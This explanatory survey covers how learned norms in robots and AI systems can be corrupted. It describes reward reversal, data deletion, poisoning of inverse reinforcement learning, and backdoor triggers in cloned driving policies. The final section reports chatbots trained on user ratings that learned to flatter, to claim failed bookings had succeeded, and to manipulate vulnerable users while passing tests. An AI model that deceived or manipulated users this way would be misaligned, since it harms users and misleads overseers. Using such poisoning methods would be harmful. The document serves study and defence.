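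In the earlier example, 98 shoppers paid and two stole. If an operator discards 97 of the honest recordings, one buyer and two thieves remain in the data, and an agent that maximises the inferred reward will then always steal. Every remaining recording is genuine, so an inspector searching for forged data would find none. To detect the deletions, the inspector would have to know how many people the operator originally recorded.

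A missing feature is easier to overlook. If the only feature is "left with the trinket", buying and stealing earn the same inferred reward. A small, harmless-looking penalty for time spent in the shop then makes the agent steal, because paying takes an extra step.

The labelling function may be the best place to hide a harmful change. If the operator redefines "paid" to include anything the agent has carried past the till, the agent can steal without its log recording a violation. The wording of the norm against theft is unchanged, and the mask still works as designed.

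Misuse is harder to hide when norms are written down, but a short addition can still undo them, as Neufeld's permission to eat the ghost did in Pac-Man. The effect of removing a mask depends on what the agent has learned. With the supervisor removed, Neufeld's agents ate far fewer ghosts if they had trained with penalties, so an operator who wanted to remove the norm completely would also have to retrain them.

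Most of these changes can also happen by mistake. An honest operator may forget a feature, or move an agent to a new shop without realising that its good behaviour depended on the cameras. Even an inspector who finds the change may not be able to tell what the operator intended.

### The robot experiment

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) tested how little an operator would need to change to make a robot harmful. They imagined a person playing a shell game against a swindler, helped by a robot called Walter whose X-ray vision shows it which cup hides the ball. Walter could point out the right cup, or it could use the same information to win the game itself or make the person lose.

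The real test used two humanoid Nao robots, each 60 centimetres tall, in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. One robot was the assistant and the other stood in for the person. Two marked positions on the floor served as buttons, which a robot pressed by walking onto them. The assistant knew which button was correct, but the "person" did not and set off towards a button selected for that trial.

About once a second, the assistant considered five actions:

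- Do nothing.
- Walk to the left button.
- Walk to the right button.
- Point to the left button.
- Point to the right button.

For each action, it predicted where both robots would end up. It inferred the person's goal from the direction of walking, extended both robots' paths, and assumed that they would stop if they came within half a metre of each other. It also assumed that the person would go wherever it pointed. It then scored each robot's final position by its distance d, in metres, from the wrong button:

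q = 1 / [ 1 + exp(−10(d − 0.25)) ]

A robot that ends up on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and one that ends up a metre away scores almost 1. Every action has one score for the person and another for the assistant, and a single line of code determines which score the assistant maximises. The assistant carries out the best action as long as the best and worst scores differ by more than 0.2.

| What the line uses | If the person heads for the correct button | If the person heads for the wrong button |
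|---|---|---|
| The person's score (helpful) | Does nothing | Points to the correct button |
| The assistant's own score (selfish) | Walks to the correct button | Walks to the correct button |
| The person's score with a minus sign (hostile) | Points to the wrong button | Does nothing |

If the person is walking towards the correct button, leaving them alone scores about 1 and pointing to the wrong button scores 0.08, so the helpful assistant leaves them alone. The minus sign changes these scores to about −1 and −0.08, so the hostile assistant misleads them. The rest of the program is identical in all three versions.

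This was a small demonstration. Vanderelst and Winfield show three repetitions of each situation, without human participants, and they programmed the robot playing the person to believe every signal. A real player would probably stop trusting the assistant after losing a few times. The design also made the change unusually easy, because the program calculated the person's score separately. But the experiment shows that helping someone and harming them can require the same predictions about what that person will do.

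### Reversing an inferred reward

Vanderelst and Winfield wrote their robot's values by hand, but an operator can reverse a reward inferred by IRL just as easily, by multiplying it by −1. This doesn't require any dishonest demonstrators. In the example with 98 buyers and two thieves, it makes the reward for stealing 3.9 higher than the reward for buying. An agent that samples its actions from the new policy steals on 98 per cent of its visits, and one that maximises the reward steals every time.

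The more accurately a learned reward captures what people value, the more precisely a reversed agent, one that minimises that reward, can act against them. Behaviour cloning is less useful to a hostile operator because a cloned policy records only what people usually do. Reversing it produces actions that people rarely take, many of which are merely pointless. A reward ranks outcomes, so a reversed agent can plan how to reach the worst ones. The ranking may still be crude. If the learner gave equally low weights to attacking the cashier and leaving through the window, the reversed agent might just leave through the window.

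An operator can also change behaviour without reversing anything. In the donation task, Oliveira and colleagues set each agent's generosity with a single weight for how much it valued the other agent having money. They used the values 0.08 and 0.27 taken from the two groups, and also tried 1 for a fully altruistic agent and 0 for a non-altruistic one. An operator could enter any of these numbers, or a negative one. A negative weight would do no more damage than zero in that task, because the agent could only give money or keep it. To do harm, an agent also needs a harmful action available to it, such as the Nao pointing to the wrong button.

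Oliveira and colleagues see readable weights as a safeguard because users and administrators could check them periodically while the system learns. Such a check would catch a reversed sign, but a drop in a weight from 0.27 to 0.08 would be harder to interpret because it might just reflect new observations.

In 2019, OpenAI accidentally reversed the sign of a learned reward while training its language model GPT-2 to continue passages of text in a positive tone. People chose the best of four continuations at a time, and the researchers trained the model on a reward learned from those choices. A penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence kept the model's writing close to natural language.

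*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a bug, introduced by a change to the code, that flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model kept writing natural language while optimizing for the lowest ratings. Because the instructions had told people to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model soon produced nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the training and discovered the problem only after the training had finished.

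OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a shorter account of the same work, suggests letting anyone who rates the text stop the training, much as the Andon cord lets workers in Toyota's factories stop production. The fault was obvious to anyone who read the output, but a hostile operator could choose a smaller change that raters might not notice, and would have no reason to give them a way to stop the training.

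Researchers have deliberately reversed an objective in drug design. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational methods for finding cancer drugs, describes a group that altered a model for designing medicines. The model had penalised predicted toxicity to keep patients safe, just as the Nao's predictions were meant to help the player. The group made it reward predicted toxicity instead, and in under six hours it generated tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, including known chemical-warfare agents. The group synthesised none of them and published the result as a warning.

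### Whether to build ethical robots at all

Winfield changed his mind within two years about what the robot experiment implied. In *The Dark side of Ethical Robots*, a blog post about the experiment, Winfield (2016) argued that the benefits of ethical robots far outweighed the risks, and that for driverless cars there might be no choice. He proposed making a robot's ethics impossible to hack by having the robot contact a secure server, which would send it a cryptographic "ticket" to enable its ethical functions.

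By the time of Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), Winfield seriously doubted whether ethical decision-making belonged in driverless cars and other safety-critical robots. The article describes three risks:

- A manufacturer might program robots to exploit vulnerable customers. Winfield compares this to Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions, and sees no technical way to prevent it, although the damage to a company's reputation is a deterrent.
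- A user or technician might choose harmful settings, deliberately or by mistake. The best protection is to have no adjustable ethical settings.
- Hackers might alter the ethical rules of a whole fleet of driverless cars. Encryption and authentication would not stop the most determined attackers, who might steal the keys.

An authentication server would not protect against a dishonest manufacturer that also ran the server, because it would approve whatever rules the manufacturer had written. Failed authentication disables the whole robot in Vanderelst and Winfield's paper, but only its ethics in the 2018 article. Under the 2018 design, someone who blocked the connection to the server would get a working robot without the ethics.

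Commenters on the 2016 post thought the problem lay in the design. One proposed spreading the ethical checks across several subsystems, including a separate processor that would shut down the robot's movements if it predicted harm to a person. This would make tampering harder for an outsider, but an operator with access to every subsystem could still change them all.

Winfield returned to the subject in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a collection of replies to critics of machine ethics. He describes a few lines of ethical code as "a single point of vulnerability" and argues that ethical robots are unusually dangerous when compromised. Elsewhere in the paper, Poulsen answers a similar worry by arguing that people could misuse any new technology and that this is not a good reason to stop research.

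*Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay on the safety of very capable AI, argues more broadly that knowledge of human preferences is dangerous however a system acquires it. A bug that reversed a system's objective would probably do more harm if the objective were about what people want than if it were about solving puzzles. A good model of people would also help a system predict their mistakes and manipulate them, and would make its work harder to check. If a system models the people who will approve its plan for a city's transport, the plan may look good because it suits their judgement, whether or not the trains would run well.

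On this argument, removing the ethical rules from a driverless car would reduce the danger less than Winfield hopes. To avoid pedestrians, the car has to predict where they will walk, and an attacker could use the same predictions to hit them. The ethical rules add a ready-made measure of how bad each outcome is for people, which would save an attacker some work. *Thoughts on Human Models* also concedes that it is hard to give a system useful tasks without any knowledge of people. Giving a few people a powerful system that did not encode their values would not obviously lead to a good future either.

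### Winning trust by imitation

An operator can do harm with norms the system has learned correctly. Oliveira and colleagues warn that bad actors could use an approach like theirs to make an agent mimic a person's cultural identity and gain the person's trust without their realising it. Unlike a human impostor, an AI agent could do this on a huge scale, and they fear such agents might infiltrate and disrupt societies. An inspector would find nothing wrong with the reward, because it would accurately describe how members of the group behave.

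The experiment did not test whether mimicry wins trust. The closest evidence is that people in the cooking game shared more after a program had helped them. This suggests that an agent could get favours from people by helping them first, but people may return a favour without trusting whoever did it.

Oliveira and colleagues call for research into when cultural mimicry is beneficial and when it is harmful. They also suggest monitoring what an agent learns from and what it does, to prevent the related problem of agents learning prejudice from the people around them. Similar monitoring could check for attempts to exploit someone's trust, but only if the person running the agent could not switch it off.

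### Who holds moral control

The person who gives a robot its orders is often not the person who set its objectives. In *Moral control and ownership in AI systems*, Gonzalez Fabre, Camacho Ibáñez and Tejedor Escobar (2020) examine how people can lose moral control over AI systems, so that no human judgement governs what the systems do. They argue that anyone who adopts a system also adopts the objectives and view of the world built into it. A shop that buys a robot acquires the maker's choice of features and weights, probably without seeing them.

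How much control a person keeps depends on their role. A decision support system only offers information or advice, and Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues consider this the least problematic arrangement. But people may follow the advice because it saves time, or because they would have to justify ignoring it. A dishonest operator could exploit this by biasing the advice and leaving an employee to make the final decision and take the blame.

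A semi-autonomous system sometimes hands control to a person, who may have stopped paying attention after a long period with nothing to do. A fully autonomous system needs no operator while it is running, and unless its programmers anticipated every situation, it may do things that nobody decided on.

Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues want people to be able to trace the inputs, processing and outputs at every point in a network of machines. If a shop robot started stealing, records of these could help establish whether the maker, the shop or a technician had changed the weight it gives to paying. Without them, it would be hard to hold anyone morally or legally responsible. The records would also have to be protected from the operator, because someone who can change a weight may be able to delete them.

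### Refusing the operator

A robot could protect other people by refusing its operator's orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies refusal in a version of the assistance game where a person gives orders and a robot decides whether to follow them. The robot uses IRL to estimate the reward from the orders, then takes the action that seems best.

Milli and colleagues prove that when a person is not perfectly rational, the best robot that infers the person's preferences gets more reward on average than one that always obeys, but only by sometimes disobeying. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

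The advantage of a robot that can disobey depends on how well it models the person. If its model leaves out features that matter to the person, the robot disobeys too often and may do worse than an obedient one. Adding irrelevant features to the model makes the robot more obedient. Since any model of human preferences is likely to be wrong somewhere, Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now.

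This kind of disobedience does not protect anyone from a hostile operator, because the robot is still trying to do what the operator wants. If a thief mistakenly ordered the robot to pay in an unguarded shop, the robot might steal the trinket instead. To refuse to steal, the robot needs a standard that does not come from its operator.

Any such standard will sometimes give the wrong answer. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins, whose criticism Poulsen and colleagues answer, imagine a drunk woman trying to escape domestic violence in a car that tests its driver's breath. If the car never starts for a drunk driver, it leaves her in danger, but if it weighs the consequences and starts, she may kill two other people. Poulsen would not give such a device any moral discretion, because its central purpose is safety.

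The critics also ask whether a care robot should bring a patient a fourth glass of wine. Neely, another contributor to the replies, thinks this depends on the robot's job. If the patient has agreed to let the robot look after their health, it should probably refuse. If the robot is only there to fetch things its owner can't reach, it should bring the wine. Even a care robot might reasonably bring it to someone who is dying and wants to be comfortable. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson suggest that the robot should contact the patient's doctor if the doctor has asked to be told about heavy drinking.

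Asking a second person to confirm an order can cost less than either obeying or refusing it. Suppose staff order a shop robot to carry unpaid goods outside 100 times a month, and 99 of these orders are legitimate stock transfers and one is a theft. Each wrongly refused order wastes 5 dollars of staff time, and asking a second employee to confirm an order costs 1 dollar.

| Robot's response | Loss if the thief wants a 30-dollar trinket | Loss if the thief wants a 1,000-dollar watch |
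|---|---|---|
| Obeys every order | 30 | 1,000 |
| Refuses every order | 495 | 495 |
| Asks a second employee every time | 100 | 100 |

The shop does best if the robot obeys for the trinket but asks the second employee about the watch, provided that employee isn't helping the thief. The robot could ask only about expensive goods. In an emergency there may be no time to ask, and a wrong refusal can then do far more than 5 dollars' worth of harm.

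Refusal also makes mistakes harder to correct. A robot that has learned a wrong norm may refuse an order from the person trying to correct it. Letting the operator retrain the robot solves this problem, but a hostile operator can then train it not to refuse. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that preventing misuse is beyond the scope of engineering and needs regulation and legislation. For example, a rule that two people must approve any change to the reward would restrain an operator only if someone else could enforce it.

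## Poisoned demonstrations and how much damage they do

An attacker who cannot change a system's reward or mask may still be able to influence what it learns, either by behaving misleadingly where the system collects its data or by adding false recordings to the training data. Researchers call this poisoning. The contamination ratio, d, is the share of the training data that comes from the attacker.

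People mislead a learner for various reasons. *Vulnerabilities in Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Demonstrations* (Alipanah, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, describes research on people who misrepresent what they want so that a shared assistant will favour them, and on radar systems that act inefficiently to hide their purpose. The thesis itself is about sabotage, where the attacker wants the finished agent to perform as badly as possible.

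### Thefts in the ShopWorld sample

In the earlier sample, 98 of 100 shoppers paid and two stole. Suppose an attacker replaces a random tenth of the recordings with thefts. The share of thefts rises to

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 100% = 11.8%

and the reward gap that maximum-entropy IRL infers between buying and stealing falls from 3.9 to ln(0.882 / 0.118), or 2.0.

| Contamination ratio | Share of thefts in the data | Inferred gap |
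|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 3.9 |
| 1% | 3.0% | 3.5 |
| 10% | 11.8% | 2.0 |
| 25% | 26.5% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 51.0% | −0.04 |

An agent that samples its actions from the fitted policy now steals almost six times as often. An agent that maximises the inferred reward still pays every time, until the attacker supplies about 49 per cent of the data and thefts become the majority.

The maximising agent is much easier to corrupt if the operator adds the inferred reward to a task reward. Suppose leaving the shop quickly is worth 3 units, and an agent that stops to pay is too slow to earn them. With clean data the gap of 3.9 outweighs the 3 units, so the agent pays. A contamination ratio of 2.8 per cent reduces the gap to 3, and at any higher ratio, such as three false recordings in a hundred, the agent steals on every visit.

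### The mixing relation

Because maximum-entropy IRL matches the average feature counts in its data, a mixture of demonstrations produces a mixture of counts:

learner's counts = (1 − d) × expert's counts + d × attacker's counts

Suppose that the true reward is a weighted sum of the same features. The value of a policy is then the same weighted sum of its average counts, so values mix in the same way:

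V(learner) = (1 − d) × V(expert) + d × V(attacker)

Alipanah proves this to identify the attacker's best strategy. The attacker cannot change d or the expert's value, so the most damaging demonstrations it can supply are those with the lowest true value.

Subtracting the learner's value from the expert's gives the loss:

loss = d × [V(expert) − V(attacker)]

Now suppose that the attacker's average counts must stay within a distance ε (epsilon) of the expert's, because larger differences would attract attention. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the two values can then differ by at most ε times the size of the true weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. So

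loss ≤ d × ε × (size of the true weights)

If the true reward in ShopWorld is 50 for a purchase and −50 for a theft, the original shoppers have a value of 0.98 × 50 − 0.02 × 50 = 48, and an attacker who always steals has a value of −50. At d = 0.1, the learner's value is 0.9 × 48 − 0.1 × 50 = 38.2, a loss of 9.8. The bound is also 0.1 × 1.39 × 70.7 = 9.8, where 1.39 is the distance between the attacker's counts and the shoppers', and 70.7 is the size of the weights.

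If the attacker had to stay within a distance of 0.5, only 37 per cent of the false recordings could be thefts, and the loss would be at most 3.5. Keeping the averages similar hides an attack only from a check that compares averages, and each theft would still be obvious to anyone who watched the recording.

### Two grid worlds

Alipanah tested the attack on simulated demonstrators in two small worlds, both with a penalty of 1 for every step. In CliffWorld, the agent has ten steps to reach a goal worth 10 without entering a row of cliff squares, each with a penalty of 10. In Four Rooms, it has 50 steps to get through narrow gaps to a goal worth 1, and one hazardous square has a penalty of 3.

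Each training set contained 1,000 demonstrations in known proportions. The good ones came from a simulated expert that usually chose well but acted with some randomness. The malicious ones came from the policy with the lowest true reward among all those within ε of the expert's average feature counts. For comparison, Alipanah also mixed in demonstrations from a random policy under the same limit. Alipanah used a standard maximum-entropy program to infer a reward from each mixture, trained a new agent on that reward, and measured how much true reward the agent earned, averaging over 30 runs in CliffWorld and 24 in Four Rooms.

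In CliffWorld, 10 per cent malicious data did about as much harm as 50 per cent random data. Alipanah and Pant (2025), in *Exploiting Demonstration Vulnerabilities*, a conference poster about the same experiment, put the loss from 10 per cent malicious data at about 10 units of return. The results at the loosest limit, ε = 10, look like this (Alipanah reports them as plots, so the figures are approximate):

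| Malicious share | Average return in CliffWorld | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 10% | 6 | 10 |
| 25% | −10 | 26 |
| 50% | −40 | 56 |

The loss is close to 100 times the contamination ratio throughout, as the mixing relation predicts if the attacker's behaviour scores about 100 less than the expert's. A loss that large is possible because a fall does not end the episode, so the agent can fall repeatedly, unlike at a real cliff. To score −80 in ten steps, it has to spend at least seven of them on cliff squares.

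A limit of 10 also does little to disguise an attack. If each square counts as a separate feature, two ten-step paths that share no squares and revisit none are only about 4.5 apart. At the tightest limit in the CliffWorld plots, 0.5, even wholly malicious data lowered the return only to about 8. By the mixing relation, a 10 per cent share of such data would lower the return by less than 1 unit. Alipanah and Pant likewise report that an attacker who closely imitated the expert did limited damage even with a large share of the data. The attacker therefore has to choose between doing serious harm and passing a comparison of averages.

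Four Rooms was more robust than CliffWorld. Alipanah attributes this to its larger number of states, its longer episodes, which dilute the effect of a few bad moves, and its milder penalties. The penalties alone may explain much of the difference. At a limit of 1, wholly malicious data lowered the return by about 16 in CliffWorld and about 3.5 in Four Rooms, roughly the ratio between their penalties of 10 and 3. At a limit of 30, the loosest Alipanah tried in Four Rooms, a 10 per cent share of malicious data lowered the return by about 8, not much less than in CliffWorld. The comparison between the two worlds therefore depends heavily on how much freedom the attacker has in each. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) examines which environments an attacker can exploit in ordinary reinforcement learning by corrupting the reward signal.

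### What the attacker has to know

Alipanah's attacker knows the transition probabilities, the expert's behaviour and the true reward weights, but cannot change the learning program. Alipanah chose this assumption to find the worst case. It is an odd one for IRL, because operators use the method when nobody can write down the true reward, so an attacker who knew the exact weights would know more than the operator.

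An attacker needs very little of this knowledge to corrupt a familiar norm, though. Anyone who wants a shop robot to steal knows that the recordings should show theft. Full knowledge matters more when the attacker wants to do as much harm as possible within a tight limit on deviation, or when the true reward involves subtle trade-offs. *Adversarial Attacks in Imitation Learning (AIRL)* (2025), a project page by the same author, describes a follow-up attack on adversarial IRL in which the attacker cannot see the model's parameters.

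The experiments are also limited to maximum-entropy IRL. They use only worlds with a small number of separate states and actions, because working out the malicious behaviour in larger ones takes too much computation. None of the demonstrations, good or bad, came from humans.

### Why the damage is called disproportionate

The thesis calls the harm from 10 per cent malicious data "disproportionately severe", although losses in the same experiments grow roughly in proportion to the contamination ratio. The description is fair as a comparison with random data. If 10 per cent malicious data does as much harm as 50 per cent random data, and both kinds of harm are proportional to the contamination ratio, each malicious demonstration does five times as much damage as a random one. But the thesis also says that malicious data does up to three times as much harm as an equal share of random data, so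 the harm cannot be exactly proportional for both.

The size of the loss relative to the expert's return depends on where the reward scale starts. Poisoning 10 per cent of the data lowers the return from 16 to 6, a loss of over 60 per cent. If every ten-step episode came with a bonus of 100, the same attack would lower the return from 116 to 106, a loss of 9 per cent, though the agent would behave no differently.

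The mixing relation leaves out a third source of disproportion because its proof assumes that the finished agent reproduces the average feature counts in the data. Alipanah's agents were trained to maximise the inferred reward, as most deployed agents would be. A maximising agent's behaviour stays the same until contamination changes the ranking of two options, and then it switches completely. In the ShopWorld example with a bonus for speed, 2 per cent contamination has no effect and 3 per cent makes the agent steal every time. The near-proportional results in CliffWorld are averages over many runs, which can smooth out such sudden changes. An operator who measures a small loss at a small contamination ratio should not assume that a slightly larger ratio will do only slightly more harm.

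### When a single theft is enough

Strict constraint inference is far more fragile, because Scobee and Sastry's method rejects any constraint that a single demonstration breaks. Suppose 10,000 shoppers pay in the shop that catches 5 per cent of thieves, and one attacker steals. Maximum-entropy IRL would infer a reward gap of 9.2 between paying and stealing, and the resulting agent would steal once in 10,001 visits. The strict method would reject the ban on theft, however many honest demonstrations supported it. Without the ban, an agent would steal, because stealing in that shop returns 25 dollars more than buying.

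The attacker does not necessarily remove every related constraint. Scobee and Sastry note that the method may learn a less restrictive set instead. If the shop has two exits and the theft takes place at one of them, the learner can still forbid leaving through the other with unpaid goods. An agent could then take unpaid goods out through the exit the thief used.

Constraint learners that score actions with a neural network can tolerate some violations. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested four of them on simulated robots that had to stay on one side of a line. They made the expert take random actions, so that 20, 50 or 80 per cent of its demonstrations contained a violation. All four methods learned worse limits as violations became more common. The maximum-entropy method, which extends Scobee and Sastry's approach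 to continuous states and actions, was the most robust, but its performance fell sharply at 80 per cent.

Even with clean demonstrations, the method that held up best produced an agent that crossed the line in 40 per cent of test runs with one of the robots, a simulated running cheetah. Agents trained with two of the other methods never crossed it. The violations in the poisoned demonstrations were accidental, so an attacker who chose where to cross the line might do more damage with fewer demonstrations.

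Another approach is to tell the learner which demonstrations are worse. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, infer constraints from ranked groups of demonstrations and allow for violations of different severity. A recorded theft in a low-ranked group would then count as evidence for the ban on theft. Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *No Experts, No Problem*, similarly train agents to avoid the behaviour in bad demonstrations, and also use data of unknown quality. Both methods depend on someone recognising the bad behaviour, so an attacker might try to influence the rankings or labels instead.

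### Hidden triggers in copied behaviour

Sabotage in CliffWorld lowers the agent's average score, so ordinary testing may reveal it. A backdoor is harder to notice because the agent behaves normally until it meets a trigger. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in driving systems trained by behaviour cloning, which copies actions without inferring a reward.

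The demonstrations came from a trained program driving in a car-racing simulator. The researchers added a small coloured mark to some of the images in which the program was accelerating. They left its actions unchanged, so someone checking whether those actions were correct would have found no errors. The cloned policy learned to associate the mark with accelerating.

Marking 5 per cent of the acceleration images, or 2.31 per cent of the whole data set, made the policy accelerate in response to about 96 per cent of marked images, compared with 31 per cent for a policy trained without the mark. In normal driving, the poisoned policy's average score was 839, against 841 for the clean policy. In a further test, the attackers could show the mark up to 100 times during a drive. Showing it at random moments lowered the score from 833 to 795. Showing it when accelerating was likely to be a serious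 mistake lowered the score to an average of −4,732, with large differences between drives. A less conspicuous mark did much less harm, lowering the score from 858 to 577.

The mixing relation cannot predict this result, because it concerns average behaviour over a fixed list of features and the mark acts as an extra feature outside that list. A simple IRL system would be less vulnerable, because if its reward is a weighted sum of "bought", "stole" and a few other facts, it has no weight for a coloured mark. The labelling function that detects those facts from camera images might still learn to misread a marked scene, and so might a reward network that takes images directly. Kalra and colleagues did not test either possibility.

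The newest attacks also target robots that copy behaviour more than systems that infer rewards. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) sets out an experiment in which a robot that follows written instructions learns to move a Lego brick. The training data are 320 clean recordings plus zero, one or three poisoned ones. Three would be less than 1 per cent of the data. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) considers a dishonest supplier whose recordings look safe and would produce a safe robot if used directly. The harm appears only when the buyer uses them to train a world model, a network that generates more, artificial training data. An inspector would need to check the generated data as well as the recordings.

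Attackers can use constraint learning too. *Vulnerability Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) investigates whether an attacker who has only recordings of a controller behaving safely can use them to work out how to make it behave unsafely.

### Limiting the damage

Much recent research on flawed demonstrations assumes honest mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), for example, addresses demonstrators who fall short of the best behaviour. Random mistakes partly cancel out, but an attacker's demonstrations all push the learned reward in the same direction, so a method that copes with random mistakes may fail against an attack.

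Statisticians measure resistance to bad data by the breakdown point, the share of contamination at which an estimate can become arbitrarily wrong. *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) explains that this is 0 per cent for an average and 50 per cent for a median. Maximum-entropy IRL matches average feature counts, so one recording with an enormous count could distort everything it learns. ShopWorld is less vulnerable because no visit can contain more than one theft.

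A compromise is the trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values before averaging. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) uses it to protect ordinary reinforcement learning from corrupted data. In the poisoned ShopWorld sample, discarding the 10 per cent of visits with the most thefts and the 10 per cent with the fewest leaves a theft share of 1.8 / 80, or 2.3 per cent, close to the original 2 per cent. But the same rule removes both thefts from the clean sample. If those two shoppers had been managers entitled to take the trinket, trimming would have removed the evidence of a legitimate exception. A method that discards unusual behaviour will tend to remove minority norms along with attacks.

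No such method can help once attackers supply most of the data, unless the operator has another way to tell who is honest. *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (2022) therefore assumes that an adversary can alter any demonstrations in any way, as long as they make up less than half of the total.

Alipanah suggests learning several rewards from different subsets of the data and acting on their consensus. The same idea could repair strict constraint inference. Suppose 1,000 recordings include ten thefts, and the operator divides them into 100 groups of ten. At least 90 groups contain no theft, and each can infer the ban, because Scobee and Sastry's measure of fit depends on the proportions in the data, not the number of recordings. A majority vote then keeps the ban. If 11.8 per cent of the recordings are thefts, only about 28 per cent of randomly chosen groups of ten contain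 none, and the vote fails. With groups of five, about 53 per cent would contain none and the vote would narrowly succeed, but Scobee and Sastry found that learners with fewer demonstrations more often forbid things that are allowed.

Of the three quantities that bound the loss, an operator can most directly control the contamination ratio, by limiting how many recordings come from any one person. This works better in a shop, where a thief has to turn up for each recording, than on a website, where one person can open many accounts. The other two are harder to control directly because the size of the true weights reflects how much is at stake, and the permitted deviation depends on how well the operator can recognise bad behaviour, which Alipanah found harder in CliffWorld than in Four Rooms.

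## What has happened when deployed systems learned from their users

Companies have let chatbots learn from the public on a far larger scale than any IRL experiment. These chatbots either copy what users write, much as in behaviour cloning, or learn from users' ratings of their replies. Neither method is IRL in the narrow sense, which infers what people were trying to achieve from records of their behaviour.

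Learning from ratings is closer to IRL. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used on GPT-2, a company infers a reward from people's comparisons of replies, then trains a chatbot on that reward while keeping it close to a reference version. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same comparisons without a separate reward function, adjusting the chatbot to make the preferred reply in each pair more probable relative to the other. In both methods, as in IRL, people's choices do not reveal their reasons. A user may like a reply because it is true or because it is flattering.

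A system that learns from users can go wrong because some users mislead it, because its designers were careless, or because its operator wants it to behave that way. Each cause needs a different remedy. For example, blocking malicious accounts does not fix a reward that favours flattery.

### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that day that Microsoft had trained Tay on anonymised public data, and that it would record its conversations to tailor its speech to each person. Within hours, Tay was repeating racially and politically charged remarks and then generating its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. It had tweeted more than 96,000 times when Microsoft suspended the account, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

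Malicious users and careless design both contributed to Tay's failure. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) describes a coordinated attack by some users during the first 24 hours and admits a "critical oversight" in failing to prepare for it. Microsoft did not want this outcome, and had built filters and tested Tay with varied groups of users. Its experience with XiaoIce, a similar chatbot with some 40 million users in China, did not prepare it for the attack.

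Microsoft's apology did not explain the vulnerability, so it is unclear how much Tay had learned from its users. A chatbot that only repeats a user's words has learned nothing from them, and a better filter could stop the repetition. If it has learned from the remarks, it may produce them for other users too, and Microsoft would have to undo the learning. eWeek's description suggests that Tay both repeated remarks and learned from them. Arnold and colleagues mention Tay when they ask who trains a system and with what material. An IRL system that observed anyone who chose to take part would raise the same questions.

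### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. It did not report any attack. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen the problem and changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

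OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users' stored memories also made the flattery worse in some cases.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 2 units above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering reply 3 units higher. If the ratings have 30 per cent of the total weight, the candid reply wins by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5. If they have 50 per cent, it loses by 0.5, even though users gave the same honest ratings.

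The main cause was therefore careless design. OpenAI wanted the model to learn from what people liked, but did not intend it to flatter them. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its trial with a small number of users had the same weakness because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings, and those users liked the model. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

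### Manipulation that earns good ratings

Flattery is a mild result of training on ratings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such training could also produce worse behaviour. The researchers took a small language model that already had safety training and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

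In one test, users asked the chatbot to book things such as flights, but the booking tool always failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. A reward learned from ratings can only reflect what the raters know. IRL makes a similar error when it infers the values of shoppers who haven't noticed that the cameras are broken.

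In another test, users discussed personal problems such as drug use, and some gave good ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful behaviour. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable in this way, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their behaviour, while giving everyone else suitable advice. At that rate, someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing no vulnerable users. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

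Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety training and using a language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. Both helped in some cases, but sometimes the chatbot learned subtler manipulation instead.

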